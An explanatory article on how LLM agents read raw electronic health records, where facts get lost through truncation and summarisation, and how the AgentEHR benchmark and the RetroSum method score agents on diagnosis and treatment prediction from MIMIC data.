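# LLM agents making clinical decisions from raw health records: reliability and information loss in long histories

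## How an agent reads a patient record, and where information can be lost

An electronic health record (EHR) is the data that a hospital or clinic stores on a patient: coded tables, test results, orders and free-text notes. Clinicians read it before choosing tests or treatments, and researchers have begun to give some of that reading to agents. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that chooses a query, reads the result and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. Early agents for health records mostly looked up facts, such as a patient's medication history. Newer ones propose diagnoses, tests and treatment, and some attempt a whole consultation, including the orders at the end.

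A raw patient record, from which nobody has picked out the relevant parts, is hard for an agent to read because it contains repetition, gaps and contradictions. The agent's history of queries and results also grows with every step until developers have to cut or condense it, which can remove clinically important facts. Whether agents should act without a clinician's approval depends partly on how often this happens and how well they reason when they do have the facts.

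### What a record holds, and why it is noisy

The structured part of an EHR consists of tables of diagnoses, recorded as International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, laboratory values, vital signs, medication orders, and procedures. The notes are prose and include admission histories, daily progress notes, nursing notes, and discharge summaries. Much of the same information appears in both parts in different forms. For example, a table may hold six blood pressure readings where the note has "hypotensive overnight, now stable". Kwon, Kim and colleagues point out in *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) that checking such a sentence means deciding whether the measurements meet the clinical criteria for it.

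Much of the research on these agents uses the MIMIC databases, which contain de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers over 40,000 critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers over 65,000 intensive-care patients and a larger group from the emergency department (PhysioNet, *MIMIC-IV*).

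Kwon and colleagues had eight annotators compare 105 notes from MIMIC-III with the tables for the same patients. The tables did not support 2,195 (27%) of the 8,042 items the annotators checked. These included facts missing from the tables as well as facts that contradicted them. The rate was 42% in discharge summaries and 16 to 17% in physicians' and nurses' notes, so an agent that reads the discharge summary first because it covers a whole stay starts with the note type least consistent with the tables. In *EHRCon* (2024), an earlier count on the same database, 56% of the discrepancies concerned time. More than half of those were one-hour differences, which suggests a software fault more than careless writing.

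Much of the text in notes is also repeated from earlier notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from the Penn Medicine health system and found that 50.1% of all words were in runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. The method misses paraphrase, so the true share of repeated content is probably higher. Clinicians copy old text because they must write a new document for each visit or hospital day. Copying also keeps lasting facts in view, so an agent cannot discard repeated text as worthless.

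An agent cannot trust copied text in a patient's notes to be correct. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked the copied passages in 173 resident physicians' notes from one intensive care unit against orders, results and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. According to one note, the patient's venous oxygen saturation was still improving and the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. In fact, the saturation had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug. Outdated statements like these made up only 11% of the errors, but they were the only type that rose with the share of copied text. Most errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention.

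Medication lists conflict as well. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications as reported by patients* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) compared what older patients in the Netherlands on five or more drugs reported taking with the lists kept by their general practitioner and their pharmacist. For 72% of the patients, the three sources disagreed about at least one drug. The data date from 2010 to 2012, so the figure may have improved. About a third of the discrepancies were drugs that only the patient mentioned, which an agent could not have found in either list.

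Times in a record are often estimates. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of a nurse who may enter a wound observation at 10:13 and date it 8:20. In *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) put observers into the operating rooms of a children's hospital and found that 17% of 1,217 logged events were off by more than a minute. The error rate rose from 1.3% when nurses logged an event at once to 38% when they logged it more than twenty minutes late. A minute rarely matters, but larger errors can reverse the order of two events, such as a blood sample and the dose that changed its result. *Automating Electronic Health Record Data Quality Assessment* lists missing times and missing records among the faults that several studies report.

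One weakness of diagnosis codes is that hospitals assign them for billing. According to the documentation of MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* table, trained staff determine the codes by reading the signed notes, and the hospital bills for them at discharge, so the codes are not final during the stay. Ramadan and Liu (2025) found that 37 of 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict outcomes within a hospital admission fed their models the codes from that same admission, which gave the models information that no clinician would have had at the time. A test of an agent has the same flaw if the agent can read the codes from the admission it is being tested on.

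### The agent loop

Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTEHR*, a benchmark of clinical decisions on raw MIMIC data, write the loop down compactly. A task consists of a patient identifier, a point in time and an instruction, for instance to predict the diagnoses. At step *i* the model receives the task together with the interaction history *H*ᵢ₋₁, the sequence of all earlier tool calls and their results. It produces an action *a*ᵢ, the database returns an observation *o*ᵢ, and the software appends the pair:

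*H*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ₋₁ ∪ {(*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ)}

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call. A tool is a function the model can call by name, with arguments. The AgentEHR tools include keyword search, time filters, and direct database queries in SQL.

Other test environments use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard that software uses to exchange health records and that the major commercial EHR vendors support. FHIR divides a record into typed resources, such as an Observation for a laboratory value or a MedicationRequest for a drug order. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tools to read these resources and create new ones.

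In a hypothetical example of the loop, a 72-year-old woman has come to hospital after two days of vomiting, and the agent is asked to propose the day's orders.

1. The agent requests her active medication orders. The result has fourteen entries, one of them ibuprofen for knee pain.
2. It searches the notes of the past 48 hours and gets a long emergency department note about vomiting and poor fluid intake.
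3. It requests her creatinine, a blood value that rises when the kidneys fail to clear waste. The result is 0.9 mg/dL three weeks ago and 2.4 this morning.

At the first call, the ibuprofen was an unremarkable line among fourteen. After the third call, it is an urgent concern because the drug can injure the kidneys of a dehydrated patient, and a sound proposal has to include stopping it. A link that becomes visible only after the agent has seen both findings is called a latent correlation.

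### Why the history has to shrink

The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software resends the history each time. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The limit on how much a model can read at once would hardly matter for many patients. The median record in the Penn Medicine data had 4,285 words of notes, which a current model can handle. But the mean was 16,826 words and the longest record had 6.6 million, and the patients who need the hardest decisions tend to have long records. Records also include tables, which monitors and laboratories fill with so many timed values that Kwon and colleagues considered it infeasible to give a model all the relevant rows.

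Performance also drops well before the context window is full. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell by 14 to 85% as the text grew longer, even though it still contained every relevant fact. Researchers call this context rot. Developers therefore shorten the history early, for some kinds of work once it reaches 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

The crudest method is truncation, which drops the oldest steps or cuts off the end of an overlong result. It takes almost no computation, but it selects what to drop by age or position, whether or not that information is dispensable. In the case above, dropping the oldest step would remove the medication list.

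In history summarisation, a model writes a shorter text that replaces the history or is kept alongside it. Chen and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the summariser must decide what to keep without knowing what the agent will need later. A forward-only summary, which draws on the previous summary and the newest steps without rereading older ones, can drop a fact before its importance becomes clear. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a gradual version of the same loss, in which each round of rewriting removes some rare details until only a generic account remains. Du gives a missed allergy as a medical example.

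Developers can also store the full history outside the window and let the agent fetch pieces of it. This preserves all the information, but the agent has to know what to look for. For medical agents, the EHR is already such a store, and they can repeat any query. However, an agent will probably repeat one only if something still in the window suggests that a fact is missing.

### Five points of loss

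In the invented case, the ibuprofen can go missing at any of these points, in order:

1. The agent never queries it. Liu and colleagues make the point that an agent does not see the record as a whole; it has to build its picture from what its queries return. If it never requests the medication orders, the ibuprofen does not exist for it.
2. The software cuts it from an overlong result. Had the list run to sixty entries, with ibuprofen as the fortieth, a tool that returned the first thirty would have removed it. The software that runs the agents in PhysicianBench includes a cut for overlong outputs.
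3. A summary drops it. After the second call, "takes several long-term medications" would have looked like a fair condensation.
4. It is present but unused. The ibuprofen and the creatinine both stand in the text that the model receives, and the answer puts the kidney injury down to dehydration alone.
5. The model uses it in its reasoning but does not turn it into an order. The written plan recommends stopping the drug, and the prescription stays active.

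A final score does not distinguish these failures, which need different fixes. For example, a better summariser does not help if the agent never opened the relevant table. Graders can check the run log to see whether a fact appeared in any tool result, and whether truncation or summarisation removed it before the agent answered. Finding out why a model ignored a fact in its context window takes more work, because someone has to read through the reasoning and rule out a gap in medical knowledge. Graders can detect a missing order only if the test environment accepts orders and they inspect the record afterwards.

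### What "autonomous" means

An agent acts autonomously when it chooses its own queries, reaches its own conclusion and, if it has the tools, enters orders, all without a clinician's approval. Agents in benchmarks usually run this way, which is safe because their actions never reach a patient. Liu and colleagues load each de-identified record onto an isolated server, where a wrong prescription changes only the test data. The agents in AgentEHR return a list of answers and do not place orders. A good result in either setting is evidence about the agent's decisions, but a hospital would still need to know what happens when those decisions take effect.

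In an intermediate arrangement, a hospital could let an agent search the record alone but require a clinician to sign every order. The clinician would catch a bad order more easily than a missing one, because a proposal that leaves out the ibuprofen looks complete to anyone who hasn't read the medication list.

### Precision, recall and F1

AgentEHR and many other benchmarks use recorded care, meaning what the treating team did and coded, as the answer key. Suppose a stay has 12 recorded diagnoses and the agent predicts 10, of which 5 match. Precision is the share of predictions that match the record, 5 of 10, or 0.50. Recall is the share of recorded diagnoses that the agent predicted, 5 of 12, or 0.42. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 5 / (10 + 12) = 0.45. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so an agent gains little by listing everything. An agent that predicted 200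 diagnoses, including all 12 recorded ones, would have perfect recall but an F1 of about 0.11.

F1 gives every item the same weight, so missing a blood clot in the lung lowers the score as much as missing a vitamin deficiency. Errors in the answer key also make the score less reliable, and diagnosis codes have considerable errors. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies that compared codes with a reference standard, most often the patient's chart. Sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition who carry its code, ranged from 44 to 91% across the middle half of the results. The share of coded patients who had the condition ranged from 59 to 91%.

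If two of the five diagnoses counted as wrong in the example were real but uncoded, the agent would match 7 of the 14 entries in a complete key, and its F1 would be 0.58 instead of 0.45. Errors in the key can also raise the score, when the agent predicts a condition that was coded but that the patient did not have.

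## AgentEHR: predicting diagnoses and treatment from hospital databases

AgentEHR scores agents by F1 on six decisions that come up during a hospital stay. Liao and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released it in January 2026. In their view, earlier researchers had either given models a hand-prepared version of the case or asked agents only to look up facts. AgentEHR requires the agent to find the relevant parts of the record itself and then predict what the hospital staff diagnosed, ordered or did.

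### How a case works

The agent has to name one of six things: the patient's diagnoses, the unit the patient should move to, or the laboratory tests, microbiology tests (such as cultures for infection), drugs or procedures the patient needs.

To build a case, Liao and colleagues start from a real event in the record, such as a set of drug orders. They set the prediction time one minute before the event, delete everything recorded after that time, and use the event as the correct answer. The remaining history goes into a database file that the agent can query.

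The agent has 19 tools. Seven search the patient's record, three describe its tables and columns, four search outside sources such as PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, and three search the list of permitted answers. The other two let the agent write down its reasoning and submit a final answer. The agent may take up to 100 turns, with at most 64,000 tokens in its context window.

Every answer must come from a fixed list of candidates. For diagnoses, the list has 283 broad categories from the Clinical Classifications Software, a standard grouping of ICD codes. For example, an agent that finds a blood clot in a large vein must submit "Phlebitis; thrombophlebitis and thromboembolism". The search tools match the agent's wording to the list by keyword, similar spelling or similar meaning.

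The benchmark has 9,771 cases in three subsets. Two come from MIMIC-IV, which Liao and colleagues split into common and rare cases. They weight each correct answer by one divided by the number of times it occurs in the data, then average these weights to score the case. Cases that score above the mean go into the rare subset. A case with one very rare diagnosis and several common ones can therefore count as rare. The third subset comes from the older MIMIC-III database, which has different tables.

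A diagnosis case in the common subset averages 3,041 records from 24 tables, spread over 371 days, and has 12 correct answers. Cases in the other tasks average fewer records, except for transfers, which average 3,238.

### Scores on common cases

Liao and colleagues tested ReAct, the plain agent loop, with five models. Its F1 averaged over the six tasks was 0.15 to 0.18 for three Qwen3 models, 0.23 for GPT-5-mini and 0.25 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The largest Qwen3 model had the lowest score, but it ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have reduced its accuracy. GPT-5-mini and Grok used a wider range of tables than the two smaller Qwen models, which kept returning to a few, especially the laboratory results.

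Grok achieved the highest average score of any method, 0.288, using RetroSum, the summarisation method that Liao and colleagues propose. The table shows how much the scores differ by task.

| Task | Candidates | Correct answers per case | ReAct, lowest to highest model | Best of any model and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 283 | 12.0 | 0.10–0.43 | 0.47 |
| Laboratory tests | 1,170 | 30.3 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.30 |
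| Microbiology | 171 | 5.6 | 0.13–0.20 | 0.23 |
| Prescriptions | 1,813 | 7.7 | 0.07–0.17 | 0.19 |
| Procedures | 231 | 2.5 | 0.25–0.38 | 0.38 |
| Transfers | 38 | 1.0 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.32 |

The transfer scores are hard to interpret because the instructions ask the agent for several plausible units, but each case has only one correct unit. An agent that lists five units, including the right one, gets an F1 of 0.33. A score of 0.32 could therefore come from agents that differ greatly in how useful they would be to a hospital. One might almost always include the right unit in a list of five, while another might name a single unit and be right about a third of the time.

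### Why diagnoses score higher than prescriptions

AgentEHR is weak evidence that the models are better at diagnosis than at treatment. The best score for diagnoses is two and a half times the best score for prescriptions, but the agent has far more information when it makes the diagnoses. The diagnosis codes in MIMIC have no times, so Liao and colleagues date them one minute before discharge. The prediction time is a minute before that, so the agent can see nearly the whole stay. For prescriptions, it can see only what was recorded up to just before the drug orders, and it has to choose from more than six times as many candidates.

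In one run that Liao and colleagues published, the agent was diagnosing a man with a cancer near the pancreas that had spread to his liver. It asked for notes from the day of discharge and received the discharge summary for that same stay, which listed his primary and secondary diagnoses. The admission record also showed the discharge date, which Liao and colleagues say they removed to prevent leaks. They used a language model to condense the log for publication, so some details may be inaccurate. But if the summary was available in many cases, the diagnosis task partly consists of reading a list of diagnoses and finding the matching categories.

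Even with the summary, the agent's F1 was only 0.61. It submitted ten categories, of which seven matched the 13 in the answer key. The three that counted as wrong were:

- anaemia, although the discharge summary listed chronic anaemia and the blood tests confirmed it
- abdominal pain, which was the reason the patient had come to hospital
- cancer of the pancreas, where the key had "Cancer of other GI organs; peritoneum", probably for the same tumour.

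Three of the six categories that the agent missed were administrative: "Residual codes; unclassified", "Other aftercare", and one for screening and history of mental health and substance abuse. Without these three in the answer key, the F1 would have been 0.70, and accepting anaemia as correct would have raised it to 0.76. The agent also missed lung cancer, for which the condensed log contains no evidence.

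However, the agent also made a real clinical omission. It did not report a fluid and electrolyte disorder, even though it had seen that the patient's sodium was 127 to 130, which the laboratory had flagged as low.

When the record gives only the day of a procedure, Liao and colleagues set its time to one second before midnight. In the procedures task, an agent that has to decide which operation a patient needs may therefore be able to read an X-ray report written after the operation.

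### Rare conditions and MIMIC-III

Liao and colleagues tested the other two subsets only with the smallest model, Qwen3-30B. Its average F1 with ReAct fell from 0.16 on the common cases to 0.13 on the rare ones. With the best method, it fell from 0.21 to 0.16. On diagnoses, the best method's F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.23.

On MIMIC-III, ReAct averaged 0.13 and the best method 0.15. Liao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to data density, since these histories cover about a twentieth of the time of those from MIMIC-IV but contain about half as many records. The results for individual tasks do not fit this explanation well, because ReAct scored higher on MIMIC-III than on the common cases from MIMIC-IV in four of the six tasks. The whole decline came from diagnoses, which fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and procedures, which fell from 0.25 to 0.01.

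Only these two tasks have answers that come from billing codes and times that Liao and colleagues had to fill in, so data preparation may have contributed to the drop. For diagnoses, the length of the history may also matter. A MIMIC-III diagnosis case covers nine days on average, so the agent will seldom find codes from earlier stays. In MIMIC-IV, those codes can reveal a patient's chronic conditions.

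The transfers score rose to 0.33 on MIMIC-III, but that subset has only five candidate units. An agent that listed all five every time would also score 0.33.

It is also unclear how much of MIMIC-III the benchmark uses. Liao and colleagues say they used the complete dataset, which they describe as having about 1,000 patients, but Johnson, Pollard and colleagues count 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns in the database (*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, 2016). Either the figure of 1,000 is a mistake or the benchmark draws on a small part of the database. If it uses only about 1,000 patients, the 3,292 MIMIC-III cases include each patient more than three times on average, and the results are less independent than the number of cases suggests.

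### Six ways in which runs fail

Liao and colleagues also searched the logs of the diagnosis task for six types of error:

1. *No prediction.* The run ends without an answer that the software can read. The agent may have reached the 100-turn limit, submitted an empty answer or written one in the wrong format. In one example, it pasted a search with more than 1,000 keywords into the field for the final answer.
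2. *Exact repeats.* The agent makes an identical call at least five times in a row. One agent kept searching the admissions table for "vomiting", although the search had found nothing the first time.
3. *Single-tool loops.* The agent uses the same tool ten times in a row with nearly identical inputs, meaning that a measure of text similarity between them is above 0.95. In the example, the agent went through laboratory tests by trying one item number after another.
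4. *Multi-tool cycles.* Similar calls appear more than 15 times in the whole run, though not necessarily in a row. One agent looked up the same two infusion fluids at steps 29 and 30, again at steps 41 and 42, and was still doing so at step 99.
5. *Tool misuse.* The agent calls a tool that does not exist or gives it invalid inputs, such as the name of a column that the table does not have.
6. *No candidate search.* The agent never consults the list of permitted answers, so its own wording does not match any of them.

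All six types are errors in how the agent carried out the task, and none by itself shows that it misjudged the patient. In the example of the sixth, the agent spent 100 steps on the record and then answered with lung cancer, fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among others. Some or all of these diagnoses may have been right, but the answer was invalid because the agent had not converted them to the official categories. The most frequent errors in unsuccessful runs were failing to search the candidate list and making repetitive calls.

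Some of the low scores are therefore weak evidence of poor clinical reasoning, and a better interface might prevent them. For example, the software could reject any answer not on the list and prompt the agent to try again. A hospital would still care about these errors, since an agent stuck in a loop is of no use to a clinician waiting for an answer.

The thresholds for loops are probably too strict in some cases. In the single-tool loop example, each input is about 96 characters long, and two inputs can differ only in the last digits of the item number. Their similarity is then about 0.98, even though the agent is asking for two different blood tests. An agent that checked ten relevant tests one at a time would count as looping, even though this could be a sensible but slow approach.

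The six types also leave out clinical errors, such as overlooking a low sodium level or choosing the wrong drug. Liao and colleagues do not report how often agents retrieved the decisive facts but drew the wrong conclusion, so readers cannot tell from the error counts whether searching or reasoning is the larger problem.

### How raw the data is

Liao and colleagues describe the databases in AgentEHR as raw and noisy, which is largely fair for MIMIC itself. Johnson and colleagues combined data from two intensive care systems and other hospital sources. They removed names and shifted dates, but otherwise tried not to make assumptions about the data. According to PhysioNet, MIMIC-IV similarly combines data from a hospital-wide record system and a separate one for intensive care.

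AgentEHR also sorts each patient's events by time and fills in the missing times for diagnoses and procedures. It then groups 109,775 diagnosis codes into the 283 categories, and more than a million prescription items into 1,813 drug groups. This grouping makes scoring more lenient, since an agent does not have to find the exact code. But an agent can also get credit for the right drug group without choosing a suitable drug or dose.

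The benchmark also excludes patients without usable text in their discharge summaries and cases without an admission record, which probably makes it easier than ordinary hospital work. However, the agent must find the relevant parts of the record itself, and the preparation does not remove copied text or contradictions within the notes. AgentEHR therefore seems considerably closer to hospital data than a prepared case description, although its data are not entirely raw.

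Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-Complex*, also criticize existing benchmarks for using clean records. Their agents write SQL or Python code to query all of MIMIC-IV, which has 365,000 patients and over 500 million records, and some questions concern groups of patients. The best model gave exactly the right answer 62.3% of the time. Most of the difficulty is in combining many tables correctly. AgentEHR tests this less because it gives the agent a separate file for each patient.

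Liao and colleagues acknowledge that both databases come from the same hospital, so the scores cannot show how well agents would handle another hospital's tables and documentation practices. The benchmark also includes only the written reports on scans and waveforms, not the scans and waveforms themselves.

### Whether recorded care is the right answer key

Even without coding errors, recorded care may be a poor answer key because the staff may not have chosen the best care. Scoring against it penalizes an agent for recommending a better drug and rewards it for predicting a mistake. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *RealICU* that this scoring rewards imitation of clinicians instead of correct decisions, because clinicians act on incomplete information and the best action may become clear only later.

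Shen and colleagues tested this assumption on patients from MIMIC-IV, one of the two databases used to build AgentEHR. Senior intensive care physicians who could see the whole course of each stay reviewed 2,196 recorded actions and rated 72% as best practice, 22% as acceptable and 5% as potentially harmful. Of the 930 half-hour periods reviewed, 10% contained at least one potentially harmful action.

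These figures make it unlikely that bad care in the answer key explains the low scores in AgentEHR. About 95% of the recorded actions were at least acceptable, so an agent that predicted them well would mostly be recommending reasonable care. The more serious problem may be that the key leaves out good alternatives. Two drugs from different groups may both suit a patient, but only the one the team prescribed counts as correct. The ratings do not show how common this is, since they cover only actions the staff took. They also come from intensive care and exclude routine monitoring.

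Physicians' scores on the same cases would help explain the agents' low scores, but Liao and colleagues do not report any. If experienced doctors also reached only 0.2 on prescriptions, the low scores would be due more to the answer key than to the agents.

They do offer a defence of the benchmark's design, based on repeated sampling. They ran the diagnosis task many times per case, producing 256 answers for each, and calculated a measure called Best@K. This is the highest F1 that one would expect to find among *K* answers drawn at random from the full set. With *N* answers in total, it is the average of the best score over all possible groups of *K*:

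Best@K = (1 / C(*N*, *K*)) × Σ max F1 in each group

Here C(*N*, *K*) is the number of possible groups. Suppose an agent answers a case three times and scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Best@1 is the ordinary average, 0.37. Best@2 is 0.50, the average of the best scores in the three possible pairs (0.3, 0.6 and 0.6). Best@3 is 0.6.

Best@K rose substantially as *K* increased, for both ReAct and the summarisation methods. Liao and colleagues conclude that the tasks are difficult but solvable and that the benchmark's design is reasonable. The result supports the narrower claim that the models can sometimes produce much better answers than they usually do. Large gains would be less likely if the answer keys were mostly arbitrary.

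But Best@K uses the same key to pick the best answer, so the objection to using recorded care as the key still applies. An agent that sometimes predicts a poor decision by the treating team would improve its Best@K. The measure is also a weak guide to how an agent would perform in a hospital, where nobody has the key and a clinician with 256 different lists of diagnoses would have to work out which one to trust.

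Researchers have tried two other kinds of answer key. Shen and colleagues use the judgement of physicians who know what happened later in the stay. This can correct mistakes in the record, but it is expensive, and their physician-labelled set covers only 94 stays. These labels may also set a standard that nobody could have met at the time, because the correct action may depend on later events.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026) instead derives its answers from textbooks and guidelines in obstetrics and gynaecology. The researchers turn the guidelines into rules that software can apply to a patient's history, and cut off the record before the decision. This answer key does not depend on what one treating team did, but it can cover only decisions that guidelines clearly answer. Accuracy still fell as the records grew longer and as the decisions required more complex evidence. This suggests that long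 records are difficult for the models and that the low scores in AgentEHR are not just a result of its answer key.

### What newer models might score

The models in AgentEHR are older than today's strongest, and two of them, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, were small or fast versions even when they came out. No group appears to have published AgentEHR scores for newer models, which may do considerably better than the 2025 models' averages of 0.15 to 0.29, especially on the operational side of the task.

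Related tests give some indication, although none is directly comparable. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), agents question a simulated patient record until they reach a diagnosis. The larger models were right in 82 to 88% of 10,000 cases. However, the benchmark covers only 19 conditions, which a clinician chose because the available tools could diagnose them, and it includes only admissions that passed filters for sufficient evidence. Finding one main disease in this setting is much easier than reproducing a dozen billing categories from a list of 283.

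Results are weaker where agents have to follow a patient's treatment. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes models through the successive decisions of a hospital stay, and the best of seven reached an F1 of 0.31. *RealICU* (Shen and colleagues) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both newer than the models in AgentEHR. The best system, Gemini with a structured memory, correctly judged whether a patient was improving, stable or deteriorating only 46% of the time. Its top five recommendations covered 53% of the actions physicians considered appropriate.

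When Gemini was given the record of the whole stay, its assessments of the patient's condition matched the physicians' with an F1 of 0.99. Shen and colleagues conclude that the model has the medical knowledge but has trouble combining evidence as it arrives. This is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since the later part of a stay often shows directly whether the patient got better.

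## RetroSum: summarising a history forwards or rereading it

Unlike forward-only methods, RetroSum, the summarisation method that Liao and colleagues published with AgentEHR, rereads the original steps. To test whether this helps, they compared it with ReSum, an earlier forward-only method.

### Forward-only summarisation

ReSum was made for web search. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, wanted to help agents answer research questions that take dozens of searches. With ReAct, the plain agent loop, a run in their tests failed if the history filled the context window before the agent had an answer. ReSum works as follows:

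1. The agent starts with the question *q* and builds up its history as in ReAct.
2. When the history gets close to the limit (32,000 tokens in most of the tests), a summariser model reads it and writes a summary *s*.
3. The software deletes the history and puts the pair (*q*, *s*) in its place.
4. The agent continues from there, and the cycle repeats until it answers or runs out of tool calls.

A fact that is missing from one summary therefore cannot return in the next unless the agent finds it again.

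ReSum raised the share of correct answers by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the gain depended on the summariser. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, the largest agent in the main comparison got 12.8% right with ReAct and 12.2% with ReSum when a general 30-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. After Wu and colleagues trained that model on over 9,000 example summaries, the agent reached 16.0%, and with a much larger summariser it reached 18.8%. In tests with another agent, the gain from ReSum fell from 6.8 points at a context limit of 32,000 tokens to 2.3 points at 128,000.

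In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) have the agent summarise even more often. It rewrites a single running note at every step, and the software removes the earlier steps, so the text stays about the same length however long the task takes. The researchers trained a small model to do this by rewarding it for correct answers. On tasks that combined 16 questions, it performed 3.5 times as well as a model twice its size and used 3.7 times less memory. The training seems essential. When Wu and colleagues applied the same scheme to an agent without this training, it scored 33.3% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, compared with 45.0% for ReAct. Liao and colleagues cite MEM1 but did not test it on patient records.

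### Why a patient record may be harder to summarise

Liao and colleagues give two reasons why forward-only summaries are poorly suited to clinical work. The first is latent correlation. Everything in a record concerns the same patient, so any two findings may turn out to be connected. The second is that summaries remove exact wording and numbers the agent needs for its next step, such as the name of a column it wants to query.

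They contrast this with web research, where they consider the results of different searches less closely linked, but the contrast is probably too sharp. One of Wu and colleagues' example questions asks for a literary work based on a painter, and identifies him only by his father's cause of death, his sister, his five children and his later relationships. These facts are closely linked too. It may matter more that the web question lists its clues at the start, which helps the summariser decide what to keep. An instruction to list a patient's plausible diagnoses gives it hardly any guidance on which of 3,000 records will matter.

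### How RetroSum works

RetroSum writes a summary after every *w* steps, and Liao and colleagues set *w* to 10 in their main experiments. The summariser is the same model that runs the agent. At step *j* (10, 20, 30 and so on), it produces

*S*ⱼ = *M*(*R*ⱼ, *S*ⱼ₋₁₀, *D*ⱼ, *X*)

where *X* is the task, *R*ⱼ is the recent history (the last ten steps), *D*ⱼ is the distant history (all steps before those) and *S*ⱼ₋₁₀ is the previous summary. At step 30, for example, the summariser reads steps 21 to 30 and the summary from step 20, as a forward-only summariser would. But it also rereads steps 1 to 20 in their original form.

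The software replaces the old summary with the new one but keeps the rest of the agent's history, including every tool call and result, so by this definition RetroSum does not shorten the history. The summary is like a page of notes at the end of a long file, pointing the agent to what seems important.

An optional second part gives the agent lessons from past cases. Liao and colleagues ran the agent on 100 labelled examples for each task. After each run, the model compared its answer with the correct one and wrote lessons, some for the agent and some for the summariser. The software stores these with a numerical representation of the patient's most recent events. For a new patient, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past case and adds them to the instructions, without changing the model itself.

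### The two methods on one case

In this invented case, a 66-year-old man has had a hip replacement and has received heparin, which prevents blood clots, for six days. An agent has to propose diagnoses and treatment, with a summary after every ten steps.

At step 4, the agent requests his blood counts. The results contain about forty values, including two platelet counts (in thousands per microlitre), 290 from the day he started heparin and 140 from today. The lower limit of normal is about 150, so today's count looks almost normal. At step 17, the agent opens an ultrasound report and finds a new clot in a leg vein.

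Together, the clot and the falling platelet count suggest heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, an immune reaction to heparin. The reaction activates platelets, so clots form while the count falls. Either finding alone could be explained by the operation, since platelets often dip after surgery and clots are a known complication of hip replacement. The reaction typically begins five to ten days after the first dose, and a fall of more than half is a warning sign; this patient's count has fallen by 52%. The agent needs to connect the two findings because doctors often treat a new clot with a higher dose of heparin, which could be disastrous for him.

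With forward-only summarisation, the summary at step 10 might read "on preventive heparin, blood counts near normal, wound healing well". The software then deletes the first ten steps. When the agent finds the clot at step 17, it no longer has the platelet counts. At step 20, the summariser has only the phrase "blood counts near normal" to combine with the clot. The agent could request the counts again, but nothing in its context suggests that it should, and it recommends more heparin.

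With RetroSum, the summary at step 10 could be just as poor. But the counts are still in the history, so the agent can notice that they fell as soon as it finds the clot. At step 20, the summariser rereads the counts together with the clot finding and has another chance to connect them. It may still miss the connection, because the counts are one line in a long text and the model has to know the condition.

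The timing of summaries also matters. The original ReSum summarises only when the context window is nearly full. If the first 17 steps had fitted in the window, it would not have summarised them yet, and the agent would have seen both findings in full.

### What repeated summaries do to a fact

If each summary independently keeps a given fact with a probability of 0.95, the fact survives ten forward-only summaries with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An AgentEHR run that used all 100 turns and summarised every ten would make ten summaries. If an agent instead rewrote its notes at every step, as in MEM1, the fact would survive a 40-step run with a probability of about 0.13 at the same retention rate.

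Real summaries are unlikely to be independent, because a summariser that has kept a fact once will probably keep it again. Facts it treats as unimportant will be dropped early. In the heparin case, the first summary might keep the platelet fall with a probability of 0.70, because the count looks almost normal, and each later summary with a probability of 0.99. The probability that the fall survives ten summaries is then 0.70 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.64. This is close to the earlier figure, but most of the loss now happens at the first summary, so summarising less often afterwards would hardly help.

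Rereading stops the losses from multiplying. Each summary draws on the original steps, so its chance of containing the fact stays at 0.95 however many summaries came before. This chance may fall as the history grows, since models overlook more in long texts, but the next summary can include a fact that the previous one left out.

### Scores by model

The table shows the average F1 over the six AgentEHR tasks on the common cases.

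| Model | ReAct | ReSum | RetroSum without experience | RetroSum with experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.180 | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-235B (4-bit) | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.243 | 0.261 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.261 | 0.288 |

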